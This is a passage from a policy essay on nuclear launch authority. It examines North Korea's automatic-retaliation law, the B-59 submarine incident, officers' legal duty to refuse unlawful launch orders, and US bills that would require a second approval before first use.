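North Korea published its arrangement in a law of September 2022, which gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. If an attack by hostile forces puts the command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided beforehand. A separate clause permits nuclear use if a nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership has begun or seems close.

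The law does not define "automatically". It could mean launch by a machine or by officers with standing permission to fire, and the second is more likely for a country with a small and fairly new arsenal. Arceneaux argues that in states like North Korea, which delegate early in a crisis, preparing the weapons may look to an opponent like preparation for an attack. This would happen when military officers are gaining influence over the decision and information is least reliable.

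South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, and the law looks like a response to that. Anyone considering an attack on Kim now has to allow for nuclear retaliation after his death. But the law sets a very low threshold, because "in danger" falls well short of "destroyed" and the danger may come from conventional weapons. An air raid on an ordinary headquarters might therefore meet the condition if a North Korean officer mistook it for an attempt to kill Kim. The law may also be a bluff, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has the equipment or permission to carry it out.

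| Arrangement | What it adds to certain retaliation | What it adds to the risk of a wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Little, if the successor is slow to find | Very little, apart from rival claimants |
| Predelegation | A great deal, if several commanders hold it | Misjudgement or disobedience by anyone who holds it |
| Letter in a submarine's safe | The means to retaliate, but perhaps no order to | A captain who mistakes silence for destruction |
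| Perimeter, as Yarynich described it | A great deal, once switched on | Misleading sensors and a few isolated officers |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Unknown, since it may be partly bluff | High in a conventional war, if officers follow it |

### A submarine out of contact

Most of these arrangements end with an officer who has a weapon and no contact with the government. The best-documented case occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had found the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the Soviet submarine officers later said it never reached them. The Americans did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

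B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were nearly flat, and the heat on board was extreme. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that war might already have started above them, and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was also aboard. According to Orlov, Arkhipov and the political officer calmed Savitsky down, and the submarine surfaced.

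Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that Arkhipov had "saved the world", and that version has become famous. Other historians are more cautious. Orlov is the only witness who described an order given under water, and some of his accounts were less dramatic than others. Savitsky left no public account. In 1997 Arkhipov described a different scene, in which the submarine had already surfaced and American aircraft were flying low overhead, firing and shining searchlights. By his account, Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo, but Arkhipov realised that the aircraft were trying to signal.

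The accounts also conflict on the rules for firing the nuclear torpedo. The written orders allowed its use only on a command from Moscow, but some of the officers remembered a staff officer telling them before they sailed that they could use it if an attack holed the hull. In the popular story, three men, including Arkhipov, all had to agree to fire, but it is disputed whether his consent was formally required or merely influential.

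The evidence does not establish that one man's vote prevented a nuclear war. Readying a torpedo is some way from firing it, and Savitsky may have changed his mind without anyone's help. Orlov and Arkhipov disagree about when the incident happened and whether the submarine was under water, but both describe a loyal captain who mistook a signal for an attack and turned to the nuclear weapon. The torpedo had no known coded lock that would have stopped him, so the rule that he must wait for Moscow depended on the judgement of the officers beside him.

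## Whether senior officers can block a first strike

An American general could receive a genuine launch order from the president when no sensor has reported an attack, whereas the officers aboard B-59 had a nuclear weapon but no order to use it. The codes would match, since a matching code proves only where an order came from. Sole authority means that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, but other people have to carry it out. Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that a president cannot press a button and make missiles fly, and "can only give an authenticated order".

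### The duty to refuse

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law Congress wrote for the armed forces, officers must obey lawful orders from a competent authority. They must also question unlawful orders and ultimately refuse them. Disobeying a lawful order can bring dishonourable discharge, loss of pay and up to five years' confinement in peacetime, and any punishment up to death in wartime, according to Knight-Boyle. Carrying out an unlawful order can be punished just as severely, according to *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* (Kurtz, 2024), an article for the Air Force's university by a veteran who runs a nuclear studies department.

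| | A court later finds the order lawful | A court later finds the order unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| The officer obeys | No offence | Possible trial for a war crime |
| The officer refuses | Up to five years' confinement, or death in wartime | No offence |

The officer has to decide whether to obey without knowing for certain whether the order is legal. Feaver told the senators that officers presume an order to be legal when it comes down the chain of command from a competent authority. Military courts presume the same, so anyone who disobeys takes a personal risk unless the order is plainly criminal. No judge would rule on a launch order beforehand. Knight-Boyle points out that only the officers in the chain have to be satisfied that the order is legal, and they have lawyers beside them but are not lawyers themselves.

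Kehler testified that the tests STRATCOM's lawyers apply to strike options also apply to a president's order. The order must meet the tests of necessity (the strike must serve a legitimate military purpose), distinction (it must aim only at military targets) and proportionality. Senator Todd Young asked how sure an officer would have to be that a strike failed these tests. McKeon, a lawyer, knew of no fixed standard, because courts seldom hear such cases. Kehler could not state one from memory either.

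An officer might also ask whether the president has the authority to start the war at all. McKeon argued that a president can respond to an attack or forestall an imminent one, but needs Congress's authorisation to start a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. He did not think North Korea's mere possession of a missile able to reach the United States would count as an imminent attack. Feaver, who is not a lawyer, thought government lawyers might find some authority in the United Nations resolutions on the Korean War, which ended in 1953 with an armistice rather than a peace treaty. He also said officers might conclude that the president's powers as commander in chief were enough. Kehler agreed that such questions were part of judging an order's legality.

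Kehler told Knight-Boyle that as STRATCOM commander he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. Kurtz treats any strike outside those conditions as illegal. But the conditions come from declaratory policy, the government's public account of when it might use nuclear weapons, and a president can change that policy or insist that a crisis meets the conditions. Feaver saw similar room for discretion in the 2010 pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He inferred that the White House would decide which states were complying.

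The duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, and a disastrous order can be legal. A general who merely thought a strike reckless would have no legal ground to refuse it. Suppose a president picked a single low-yield weapon and a remote missile base with few civilians nearby. The strike might well pass the tests of distinction and proportionality, leaving the question of necessity, on which lawyers could disagree. If the option came from the black book, lawyers would already have approved it. Kehler told Senator Cory Booker in writing that more legal discussion would be appropriate if the actual situation were completely different from the one planners had assumed.

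### Down the chain

The table follows such an order from the president to the launch crews. The last column is partly inference, because the detailed procedures are secret.

| Person | What they would know | What they may do | Would refusal stop the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aide with the satchel | How the president looks and sounds | Refuse an illegal order | Probably not, if the president has the card and a secure line |
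| Duty officer at the NMCC | That no sensor shows an attack | Ask questions, call in others, refuse an illegal order | Not if a colleague or another command post sends the order |
| Defense secretary | Whatever the president and the Pentagon share | Object or resign | Probably not |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Much the same as the secretary | Advise and object | No |
| STRATCOM commander | The warning data, the war plan and legal advice | Ask questions, refuse an illegal order | It would delay the order, and perhaps stop it |
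| Launch crew | That a valid message has arrived | Refuse a plainly illegal order | Only if enough officers in the right crews refuse |

The aide may be the only one of these people in the room with the president. Everyone else would be listening over a line, and the president could sound calm without being calm. But the aide is usually a major or an officer of similar rank, and controls only the satchel.

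According to Kehler, an unprompted call from the president to the NMCC would set off much the same procedure as a warning of attack, but with no need to hurry. The officer in charge should ask why the president wanted to use nuclear weapons and bring senior officials into a conference. Kehler thought the officer should first respond "we need more information" rather than "no". But the officer could not simply stall, because other command posts also hold the codes that make an order valid.

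The STRATCOM commander is best placed to refuse. He or she sees the warning data, knows what each option would do, and has a lawyer at hand.

Launch crews have almost no information for judging whether an order is legal. Kehler, who had spent much of his early career in missile launch centres, said he had "no way to know" whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him. McKeon thought the system was meant to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that judgement and leave it to the four-star officers and the secretary. Crews can also infer little from the absence of a crisis, because the launch system was designed for a surprise attack, and an order to retaliate for one could arrive without any earlier sign of trouble.

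Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, refused to accept this arrangement, though he never said that he would disobey an order. The Air Force removed him from missile training after his question about a sane president. He asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. It argued before a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did, "because I am a human being". The board found against him, and he left the Air Force.

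The Air Force's position is consistent with Kehler's, since both leave legality to more senior officers. This addresses the law better than it addresses Hering's question about sanity. A lawyer at STRATCOM can say whether a target is a military objective, but nobody in the chain is responsible for judging the president's sanity, and presidents do not undergo the screening that missile crews do. Milley told senators in 2021 that he was not qualified to judge a president's mental health.

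### "I am not ready to proceed"

The 2017 hearing took place while Donald Trump was threatening North Korea with "fire and fury". Senator Chris Murphy said he and others feared the president was unstable enough to order a strike against the national interest. Cardin asked Kehler whether, as STRATCOM commander, he could have disobeyed a presidential order for a first strike that failed the test of proportionality. Kehler said yes. He added that reaching that judgement would mean "a very difficult conversation", but that there would be time for it in the case Cardin described.

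Other senators tried to find out what would count as illegal. Corker asked about an order that came "out of the blue", without discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler replied that he had never thought the council had to vet his orders. Senator Ron Johnson then asked whether skipping the usual process would make an order illegal. Kehler said it would not, but it would give the commander reason to find out whether the order was legal. He said he would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

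Four days later General John Hyten, who held Kehler's old post, gave a more confident answer at a security conference in Halifax, Canada. He said he would tell the president if a launch order was illegal, according to *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (Insinna, 2017). The president would then ask what would be legal, he said, and STRATCOM would offer a mix of other options. "We think about these things a lot," Hyten said, and he had already discussed the decision process with Trump.

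Johnson had asked about a president who does not take advice, but Hyten described one who does. Neither general could point to an example. Booker asked Kehler for cases in the past 50 years in which American officers had refused an unlawful order. Kehler answered that he knew of none in which anyone had intentionally given them one, but of many in which lawyers had raised and settled problems before the order went out. His answer is evidence that legal advice works in ordinary operations, but it doesn't show what a commander would do if the president rejected that advice.

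### Why a refusal might work

One argument for trusting the officers is that a first strike has no deadline. During an incoming missile attack, the silo missiles might be destroyed while officers ask questions, but a president planning a first strike loses much less by waiting until morning. A general can therefore ask for an explanation without appearing to sabotage the country's defence. Kehler said he could imagine telling the president to wait even in some situations with less time.

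Many people would also have to take part. Feaver said a large group of advisers and lawyers would weigh in, so the president would not be persuading a single officer over the telephone, and an order so extraordinary would get everyone's attention. McKeon called four-star generals "not shrinking violets". He recalled a commander who foresaw an order he thought might be illegal, on a non-nuclear matter, and began questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months in advance.

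Kurtz makes the argument most strongly. In his view, a president who orders a first strike is in effect asking the military to start a nuclear war, and senior officers would not comply just to keep their jobs. If the president began dismissing officers to find a willing one, Kurtz expects that news of the first dismissal would spread and the crisis would quickly subside. He cites as evidence three senior officials who left the first Trump administration after disagreements: Defense Secretary James Mattis, chief of staff John Kelly and Navy Secretary Richard Spencer.

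Those departures show that people in high office will give up a post on principle, but in each case the president stayed and appointed someone else. Kurtz's point about publicity is better, because publicity about a refusal might lead to the order being dropped even if the refusal could not stop it by itself.

### Getting round a general

McKeon said that if a commander refused a launch order, the president would probably first telephone the defense secretary, who would order the commander to comply. If the commander still refused, the president would need "a new Secretary of Defense" or a new commander. McKeon called this a real constitutional crisis, but he did not suggest that the commander's refusal would stand.

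Replacing the STRATCOM commander need not take long, because a deputy is already in place. Trump dismissed Defense Secretary Mark Esper by tweet in November 2020. In February 2025 he dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Brown, on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Those lawyers do not approve launch orders, but the dismissals show that a president and a secretary can act to remove several senior officers in one evening.

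The effect of replacing officers who refuse depends on what happens between refusals. Suppose each officer the president asks has the same chance, *r*, of refusing, and after each refusal there is a chance, *s*, that the attempt ends because the president relents or the cabinet steps in. Each time the president asks an officer, the chance that the officer refuses and the president goes on to ask another is *r*(1 − *s*). Summing over successive officers gives a chance of eventual launch of (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*(1 − *s*)).

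| Chance that each officer refuses | Launch, if nothing ever ends the attempt | Launch, if each refusal has a 20% chance of ending it | Launch, if each refusal has a 50% chance of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| 95% | 100% | 21% | 10% |

Unless something ends the president's attempt to launch, even very principled officers only delay it, but the delay matters because it gives other people time to act. The real figures could be better or worse than these, because one refusal might encourage the next officer to refuse, but a president choosing a replacement would look for someone likely to obey.

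Senator Edward Markey thought this selection had already happened. He told the hearing that nobody should rely on officers to resist the president when the president had hired nearly all of them. Kehler said that for his own appointment, the defense secretary interviewed several candidates and recommended one, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. McKeon said that Barack Obama had personally interviewed most candidates for the top commands. Merit and experience count, but a president who wanted a compliant commander would have a chance to choose one long before any crisis.

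Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College said that nothing prevents the president or the secretary of defense from giving the order directly to the STRATCOM commander, who would then have to judge its legality alone (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021, *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*). James Joyner of Marine Corps University said that orders normally pass through the chairman by custom, but that the chairman has "zero authority to countermand the president".

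A launch order might bypass even the STRATCOM commander, because published sources do not settle whether it has to go through that post or can pass from the Pentagon straight to the crews. The best answer to the bypass problem is Feaver's reply to Greenberg and Jacobson that an order that skipped the chairman "should raise red flags" and that officers should investigate before acting. But that protection depends on the officers who receive the order noticing the omission and thinking it important.

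### Schlesinger and Nixon

In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened, President Richard Nixon's erratic behaviour worried his defense secretary, James Schlesinger. Schlesinger told military officers to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. Knight-Boyle cites Schlesinger's New York Times obituary for this. The story depends largely on Schlesinger's recollection, and no written version of the instruction appears to have been found.

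The Pentagon's chain of command at the time ran from the president through Schlesinger, as secretary of defense, to the commanders. Kissinger had no official place in it. Knight-Boyle writes that subordinates had no obligation to follow the instruction, and an officer who waited for either man's approval would have been giving him a veto that no law provided. Nixon resigned that August without giving a launch order, so nobody found out whether officers would have followed the instruction.

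### Milley in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Milley, the chairman, to ask about the danger of Trump ordering a strike. *Peril*, a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, quotes a transcript in which Milley assured her that "we're not going to do anything illegal or crazy". The same day, Democrats wrote to Milley and the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, asking both men to commit themselves not to carry out any order from Trump to use nuclear weapons (Senator Markey's office, 2021). Taken literally, the request included a lawful order to retaliate after an attack.

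Milley then met the senior officers responsible for nuclear operations. According to the book, he went over the launch procedure and reminded them that only the president could order a strike. He told them to follow the procedure whatever anyone said, adding, "And I'm part of that procedure." He asked each officer to confirm that they understood. PBS's *Why Milley secretly secured nuclear codes* reported that the meeting was a routine quarterly check, already on the calendar, and that the officers confirmed they would call Milley if any nuclear order arrived.

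When the book came out in September 2021, Senator Marco Rubio called on President Joseph Biden to dismiss Milley, and Trump accused the general of treason. Biden expressed great confidence in him. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon policy official, objected on legal grounds in *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (2021). Under federal law, the chairman's oversight of the commands "does not confer any command authority", and the chairman may pass on orders but does not control them. Trachtenberg worried that Milley's reported words might lead people to think a launch needed his involvement, or even his approval.

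Milley defended himself in a memorandum to Congress (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2021), writing that the chairman is in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command. He based that role on presidential and Pentagon directives, and the documents he listed as containing the procedures are all classified. According to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021), he denied trying to "usurp authority" or insert himself into the chain of command.

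On this account, Milley told officers to hold the conference that the rules already provided for, and to make sure he was in it. Following that instruction would have delayed an order by the length of a phone call. If Milley meant that no order could go out without his consent, he was claiming a power he did not have. The memorandum and the PBS account support the milder interpretation, but the directives that would settle how far his role extends are secret. William Jackson, who directed an arms control advisory committee under Jimmy Carter, went further in a letter to the magazine Arms Control Today, *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* (2021). He took Milley's statements as evidence of a military check on the president. William Perry had warned that no such check exists, but Jackson thought someone of Perry's experience could not have overlooked it. In his memorandum, Milley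 claimed only a right to join the conversation, which would not let him block an order.

Perry's co-author, Tom Collina, took almost the opposite view in Defense One's *Generals Should Not Have to Break the Rules to Prevent Nuclear War*. If the book was accurate, he wrote, Milley had probably acted illegally, and his instruction might not have worked anyway because the officers could still have chosen to obey the president. Collina still thought Milley was right, and blamed the policy that had put him in that position. Just Security's *2022 Update* (2022), a legal commentary, describes those days as a nuclear command and control crisis. There is no public evidence that Trump considered ordering a strike, so the crisis was one of confidence in the president. Milley's instruction, like Schlesinger's, was never used.

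### The claim about General Caine

On 20 April 2026, during the war with Iran, the retired CIA analyst Larry Johnson said on a podcast that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes at an emergency meeting the previous Saturday, and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told him no. International Business Times UK's *Who Is General Dan Caine?* reports that Johnson named no sources and that no official has confirmed the claim. A White House spokesperson told Newsweek it was false. The claim had nearly two million views on X by the time the fact-checking site Lead Stories looked for matching news reports and found none.

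There is no good reason to believe the story on this evidence. It also doesn't fit the launch procedure well, because the president's code only identifies the president to a command post, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no power to withhold it. If Caine did object to something at that meeting, he was giving advice, which is the chairman's ordinary job, and Trump accepted it.

### Whether generals should have a veto

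Many people who would like officers to stop a reckless president are uneasy about giving them that power. Truman reserved the decision for the president because he did not trust the military with it. A general who could block a launch at will would hold part of the power that Truman refused to give the military. Rubio warned the 2017 hearing against "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command who would disobey any order they disagreed with. He added that voters consider whether to trust a candidate with nuclear weapons when they choose a president.

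The national security specialists Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, quoted by Knight-Boyle, wrote in 2017 that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing would be "unreliable" and constitutionally harmful. Kehler feared that mixed signals from Washington could weaken deterrence and bring "confusion, or paralysis" to the crews at a critical moment. Senator James Risch told North Korea from the committee room that lawyers would not be arguing about proportionality in the heat of battle. A commander's willingness to refuse an order may reassure Americans, but it may also lead an enemy to doubt that a launch order would be carried out.

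The objection is weaker when an officer refuses an order on legal grounds. Elected legislators wrote the code that requires officers to refuse unlawful orders, so a general who follows the code is submitting to civilian control. A general can also ask questions and insist on a conference without undermining that control, provided he obeys if the order is lawful and the president stands by it. Secretly agreeing to ignore the president, or refusing a lawful strike because it seems unwise, would undermine it. Joyner drew a similar line over Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart. He said it was sound to reassure China that the United States had no plan to attack, but that a promise to disobey an order to attack would have been "highly inappropriate".

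LeMay's readiness to strike massing Soviet aircraft on his own judgement is another reason for caution, because officers who feel free to disregard a president may do so to launch as well as to prevent a launch.

Trachtenberg considers the Twenty-fifth Amendment the proper remedy for an unfit president. It gives the decision to civilians, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet. But they have to agree and write to Congress, and the president may give an order before they meet. Pence declined to use the amendment in January 2021. It could still work together with the officers' questions in peacetime, because a general who delays an order for some hours gives the cabinet time to decide who should give orders.

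### A president already at war

Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day. He thought there was far less protection against a president "being erratic in a war". Kehler also thought an order outside a crisis or war was the least likely case. He expected a president who brought up nuclear weapons to be in a crisis with a nuclear-armed opponent or a regional war that had grown beyond what anyone had planned.

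In such a war, most of the safeguards the optimists rely on become weaker. Kehler's first question would have been why the president was waking him, and in a war everybody would already know the answer. The president's authority to use force would be clear if Congress had declared war, and the military advantage of a strike would be easier to argue. STRATCOM might have been preparing the option for days, with lawyers approving each version. The Pentagon's current review aims to add limited options for this kind of conflict. The decision might also have a real deadline, because troops were dying or an enemy missile force was about to disperse. The penalty for wrongly refusing an order would have risen from five years' confinement to death.

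During a war, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the commanders and probably some allies would already be talking to the president every day. They would know far more about the reasons for a first-strike order than if it came without warning, and could argue against it earlier. But most of their arguments would be about whether the strike was wise, and an officer who loses that argument has a duty to carry out the order if it is lawful.

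## Proposals to require a second approval for first use

Most of the reform proposals would make first use unlawful unless someone besides the president had agreed, which would give officers a legal ground for refusing to carry out a first strike.

The second approval would have to come before the order went out. Blair thought a STRATCOM commander who tried to cancel an order after the NMCC had sent it would almost certainly be too late. Officers at the NMCC and staff at every alternate command post that holds the codes would therefore have to check for the second approval before sending an order.

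Engineers could enforce such a rule by requiring a second official to supply part of the code that unlocks the weapons. But killing that official would then block retaliation as well. The main proposals avoid this problem by changing the law or the procedure instead of the codes. Officers could therefore still send an order that broke the rule, and somebody would have to decide in a crisis whether a strike counted as first use.

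### A vote of Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to give the second approval. Their *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would bar the government from spending money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and the declaration expressly authorised the strike. Congress last declared war in 1942.

If first use required a declaration of war by Congress, a command post could apply the rule without new equipment. Declarations of war are public, so the duty officer would know whether Congress had passed one.

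Deciding whether a strike was first use would be harder. Under the bill, every nuclear strike is first use until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. Read literally, that wording would forbid launch under attack, because the enemy's warheads would not yet have landed. It would also give the secretary and the chairman a power over retaliation that neither has today, since a president who could not reach them would have nobody to confirm the attack. Blair read the 2017 version as leaving the president free to answer a confirmed attack, and the sponsors may intend only that, but the text still needs clearer wording.

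Markey introduced the Senate bill on 22 January 2025 with six co-sponsors, and Lieu introduced the House version the next day. In mid-2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*, still listed the House bill as in committee. Neither version appears to have advanced since, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Earlier attempts failed. The 2017 bill had 81 co-sponsors in the House, one of them a Republican, but never came to a vote. In 1972 the Senate rejected a similar proposal by Senator William Fulbright by 68 votes to 10.

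### A certificate from the cabinet

Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would keep the second approval inside the executive branch. The defense secretary would have to certify to five leaders of Congress, no more than seven days before the strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders would have no vote, and because the bill sets no minimum notice, they could receive the certificate a minute before the launch. The bill also does not provide for sending a copy to the NMCC, so the officers there would have to ask the secretary whether the certificate existed.

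The secretary would not have to certify a strike under a declared war, a response to a nuclear attack, or a strike in a "launch-on-warning scenario". The bill defines that scenario as the detection of a missile that would hit the territory of the United States, a NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The missile need not be nuclear, so in a conventional war in which missiles hit allied bases every day, the exception could apply almost continuously. Peters presumably did not intend this, since his office says the exceptions protect the country's ability to defend itself and its allies from nuclear attack.

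Peters first offered the measure as an amendment to the 2025 defence act, then introduced it as a bill, H.R. 3564, in May 2025. His office lists William Perry, the former defence secretary, among the measure's endorsers. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup, and it too will lapse in January.

Under Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman's 2017 plan, the defense secretary would confirm that a first-use order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name someone else to act for them, and neither step would be necessary under "conditions of enemy attack". In practice, officers at the NMCC would check the president's card as they do now, then wait for the two confirmations. They would also need a way to identify the two officials, perhaps cards like the president's.

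Blair also thought the secretary's role would protect against an intruder who had forged a presidential command. He thought the attorney general's certificate would be a rubber stamp unless government lawyers settled firm guidelines in advance. Singh (2018), a political scientist in London, compares the main options in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* and prefers this plan to any involving Congress. A president could adopt it by executive order, without a new law, but none has.

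### Blair's changes and a declared policy

Blair thought no single reform would be enough. Some of his proposals, such as scrapping the silo missiles and ending launch on warning, concern false alarms more than reckless presidents. On first use, he wanted a law prohibiting it and much closer consultation with Congress.

The defense secretary would have to brief the four top leaders of the House and Senate, and the senior members of the committees that handle defence spending, on any change that brought a war plan closer to use. If the planning departed from the lawmakers' shared view, the secretary would have to tell the president, the vice president and the national security adviser. The vice president could then consider whether the president was fit to continue. Congress would get warning and a chance to object, but could not veto the order. Blair was unsure whether Congress could dictate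 the chain of command, so he suggested that it withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch changed the procedure itself.

The government could also declare a policy of no first use, as China and India have. Joe Biden, then vice president, said in January 2017 that it was hard to imagine a plausible case in which first use would be necessary. But as president he kept the option of first use, and Trump's officials have said the current review will not change declared policy.

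A no-first-use declaration alone would give a command post little to check an order against, since a president can change declared policy. Blair hoped that planners would take the policy seriously and rewrite the war plans. That would slow a president down in some cases, because planning a new strike can take hours or days. But the black book would still contain options written for retaliation, and a president could order one of them when nobody had attacked.

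### Two cases

A president could order a nuclear strike in peacetime, when no sensor has detected a launch. A president could also order a small nuclear strike when American troops are losing a conventional war against a nuclear-armed state, to stop the enemy's advance.

| Proposal | Quiet day | Conventional war with a nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use Act | Illegal, and officers know Congress has not voted | Illegal unless a declaration of war expressly authorises the strike |
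| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act | Defense secretary must certify it | No certificate needed if Congress has declared war or, read literally, if a missile is heading for allied territory |
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general must certify it | Both must certify it, unless the fighting counts as "enemy attack" |
| Blair's consultation | Little effect, because there has been no planning to report | Leaders of Congress hear of the planning and can object |
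| Declared no first use | Against policy, which the president can change | Against policy, with more pressure to change it |

Both bills and the Betts and Waxman plan would help if a president ordered a first strike when there was no crisis. A colonel could ask the president whether Congress had voted or the secretary of defense had approved the order, which is much easier than asking, as officers must now, whether the strike is proportionate.

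If Weaver and Kehler are right, war is the more likely case, and the proposals would do less there. The wartime conditions that make an order harder for officers to refuse would also make it easier for an attorney general to certify. Blair's consultation, by contrast, would be most useful in a war that built up slowly. Only Markey and Lieu's bill would put a firm legal barrier in front of the president in both cases, including the one where a president would resist it hardest.

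Requiring Congress to authorise a strike would be a weaker check in a long war. Blair pointed out that once Congress had given its approval, the president would keep the power to strike as circumstances changed and could still make a terrible decision weeks later.

### Can Congress bind the commander in chief?

Knight-Boyle thinks that limiting how a president uses forces in a war that has already begun could raise serious constitutional problems. Singh supports this by noting that the Articles of Confederation gave Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to direct their operations. The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 kept the power over rules but dropped the power over operations, which suggests that they meant operations to belong to the president.

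Singh cites the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash for the opposing view, that Congress has complete power over the military and the president commands only where Congress has given no direction. Nobody doubts that Congress could refuse to buy nuclear weapons. Singh accepts that a complete ban on first use might be constitutional, though he thinks it unwise. Stephen Mulligan, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in 2017 that the constitutional question had no clear answer.

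The courts probably would not rule in time on whether the statute was constitutional, since judges have a long history of declining to rule on war powers. Government lawyers would decide while the officers waited. The statute would still strengthen the position of an officer who refused, because an order to carry out a strike that Congress has expressly forbidden is much closer to the plainly illegal order that military law requires officers to disobey. But if the Justice Department advised that the statute was unconstitutional, an officer might go back to presuming that the order was lawful.

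Certification raises a different constitutional objection. Knight-Boyle argues that the requirement would in practice let the defense secretary and the attorney general, neither of whom is elected, veto an elected president. Singh replies that the secretary would only authenticate the order and the attorney general would only judge its legality, so both might certify a strike they thought foolish. This answers the objection if the attorney general judges legality honestly, but it also means the plan would not prevent a disastrous strike that was legal.

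### Attack, delay and allies

Any rule that covers only first use must define first use, and Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether "conditions of enemy attack" existed. A dispute over that question could use up the time the president had. Blair gave the example of a North Korean nuclear strike that looked imminent and could not be stopped by other means. Markey and Lieu's bill would require Congress to declare war before the president could pre-empt such a strike with nuclear weapons. Peters's bill would not count a missile still on its launch pad as a launch, so the secretary would have to sign, but that could take only minutes.

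A president who wants to strike first seldom faces a deadline that short, and Singh accepts a minor delay in every case except pre-emption. The more practical worry is that an official might be unreachable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defense secretary and the attorney general are each out of contact 5% of the time. Requiring both to certify would then delay about 10% of lawful orders. If each had an equally reachable deputy who could certify instead, the figure would fall to about 0.5%. Betts and Waxman allow for such stand-ins, but having more people who can certify makes it easier for a president to find one who is willing.

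Governments seem to be most concerned that requiring a second approval would weaken deterrence. American allies rely on Washington's threat to use nuclear weapons first if they are about to lose a conventional war, and Singh fears that some might build their own weapons if Washington gave up that threat. He cites Secretary of State James Baker, who warned Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. The administration had privately ruled this out, but the Iraqis did not know that. Under Markey and Lieu's bill, they would have known that Baker was threatening something the president could not lawfully do.

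Allies would lose less than this suggests. Both bills would leave the president free to retaliate for a nuclear attack on an ally, and Peters's bill and the Betts and Waxman plan would still allow first use if the president got the certificates. Dumbacher notes that in October 2022 the United States said it would use conventional forces to counter any Russian nuclear use in Ukraine. The existing promise to allies is not certain to be kept either. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* reports that 72% of respondents would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on the United States, but only 44% would if the victim were a NATO ally.

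### Officials the president can dismiss

A president appoints the defense secretary and the attorney general and can dismiss both. Knight-Boyle doubts that an appointee would be much of a check, and Singh acknowledges that the plan might encourage presidents to fill the two posts with loyalists or relatives.

Singh answers that a dismissal would damage a president politically, as it did Richard Nixon in October 1973. Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, then dismissed Cox. This all took only hours, but the scandal permanently weakened Nixon's presidency. Singh thinks the prospect of a similar scandal would deter all but the most determined president from ordering an illegal strike, and that if it did not, "a political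 massacre would be infinitely preferable to a nuclear one."

The precedent is less reassuring than Singh suggests. Nixon needed only three tries to find a willing official, and the scandal that follows a nuclear strike cannot undo it. Singh also notes that the Senate must confirm a new secretary or attorney general, but an acting official can do the job in the meantime.

Recent practice at the Justice Department makes the attorney general look like the weaker of the two safeguards, since one who relied on the president's own findings would certify almost anything. Jack Goldsmith, who once ran the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law, wrote about this early in the Iran war in *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, for the site Executive Functions. The same office had approved strikes on suspected drug boats by relying on Trump's own finding that the country was in an armed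 conflict with the cartels, which Goldsmith considers legally dubious. He expected the office to defer in much the same way if Trump claimed a need to use nuclear weapons.

### What the public wants

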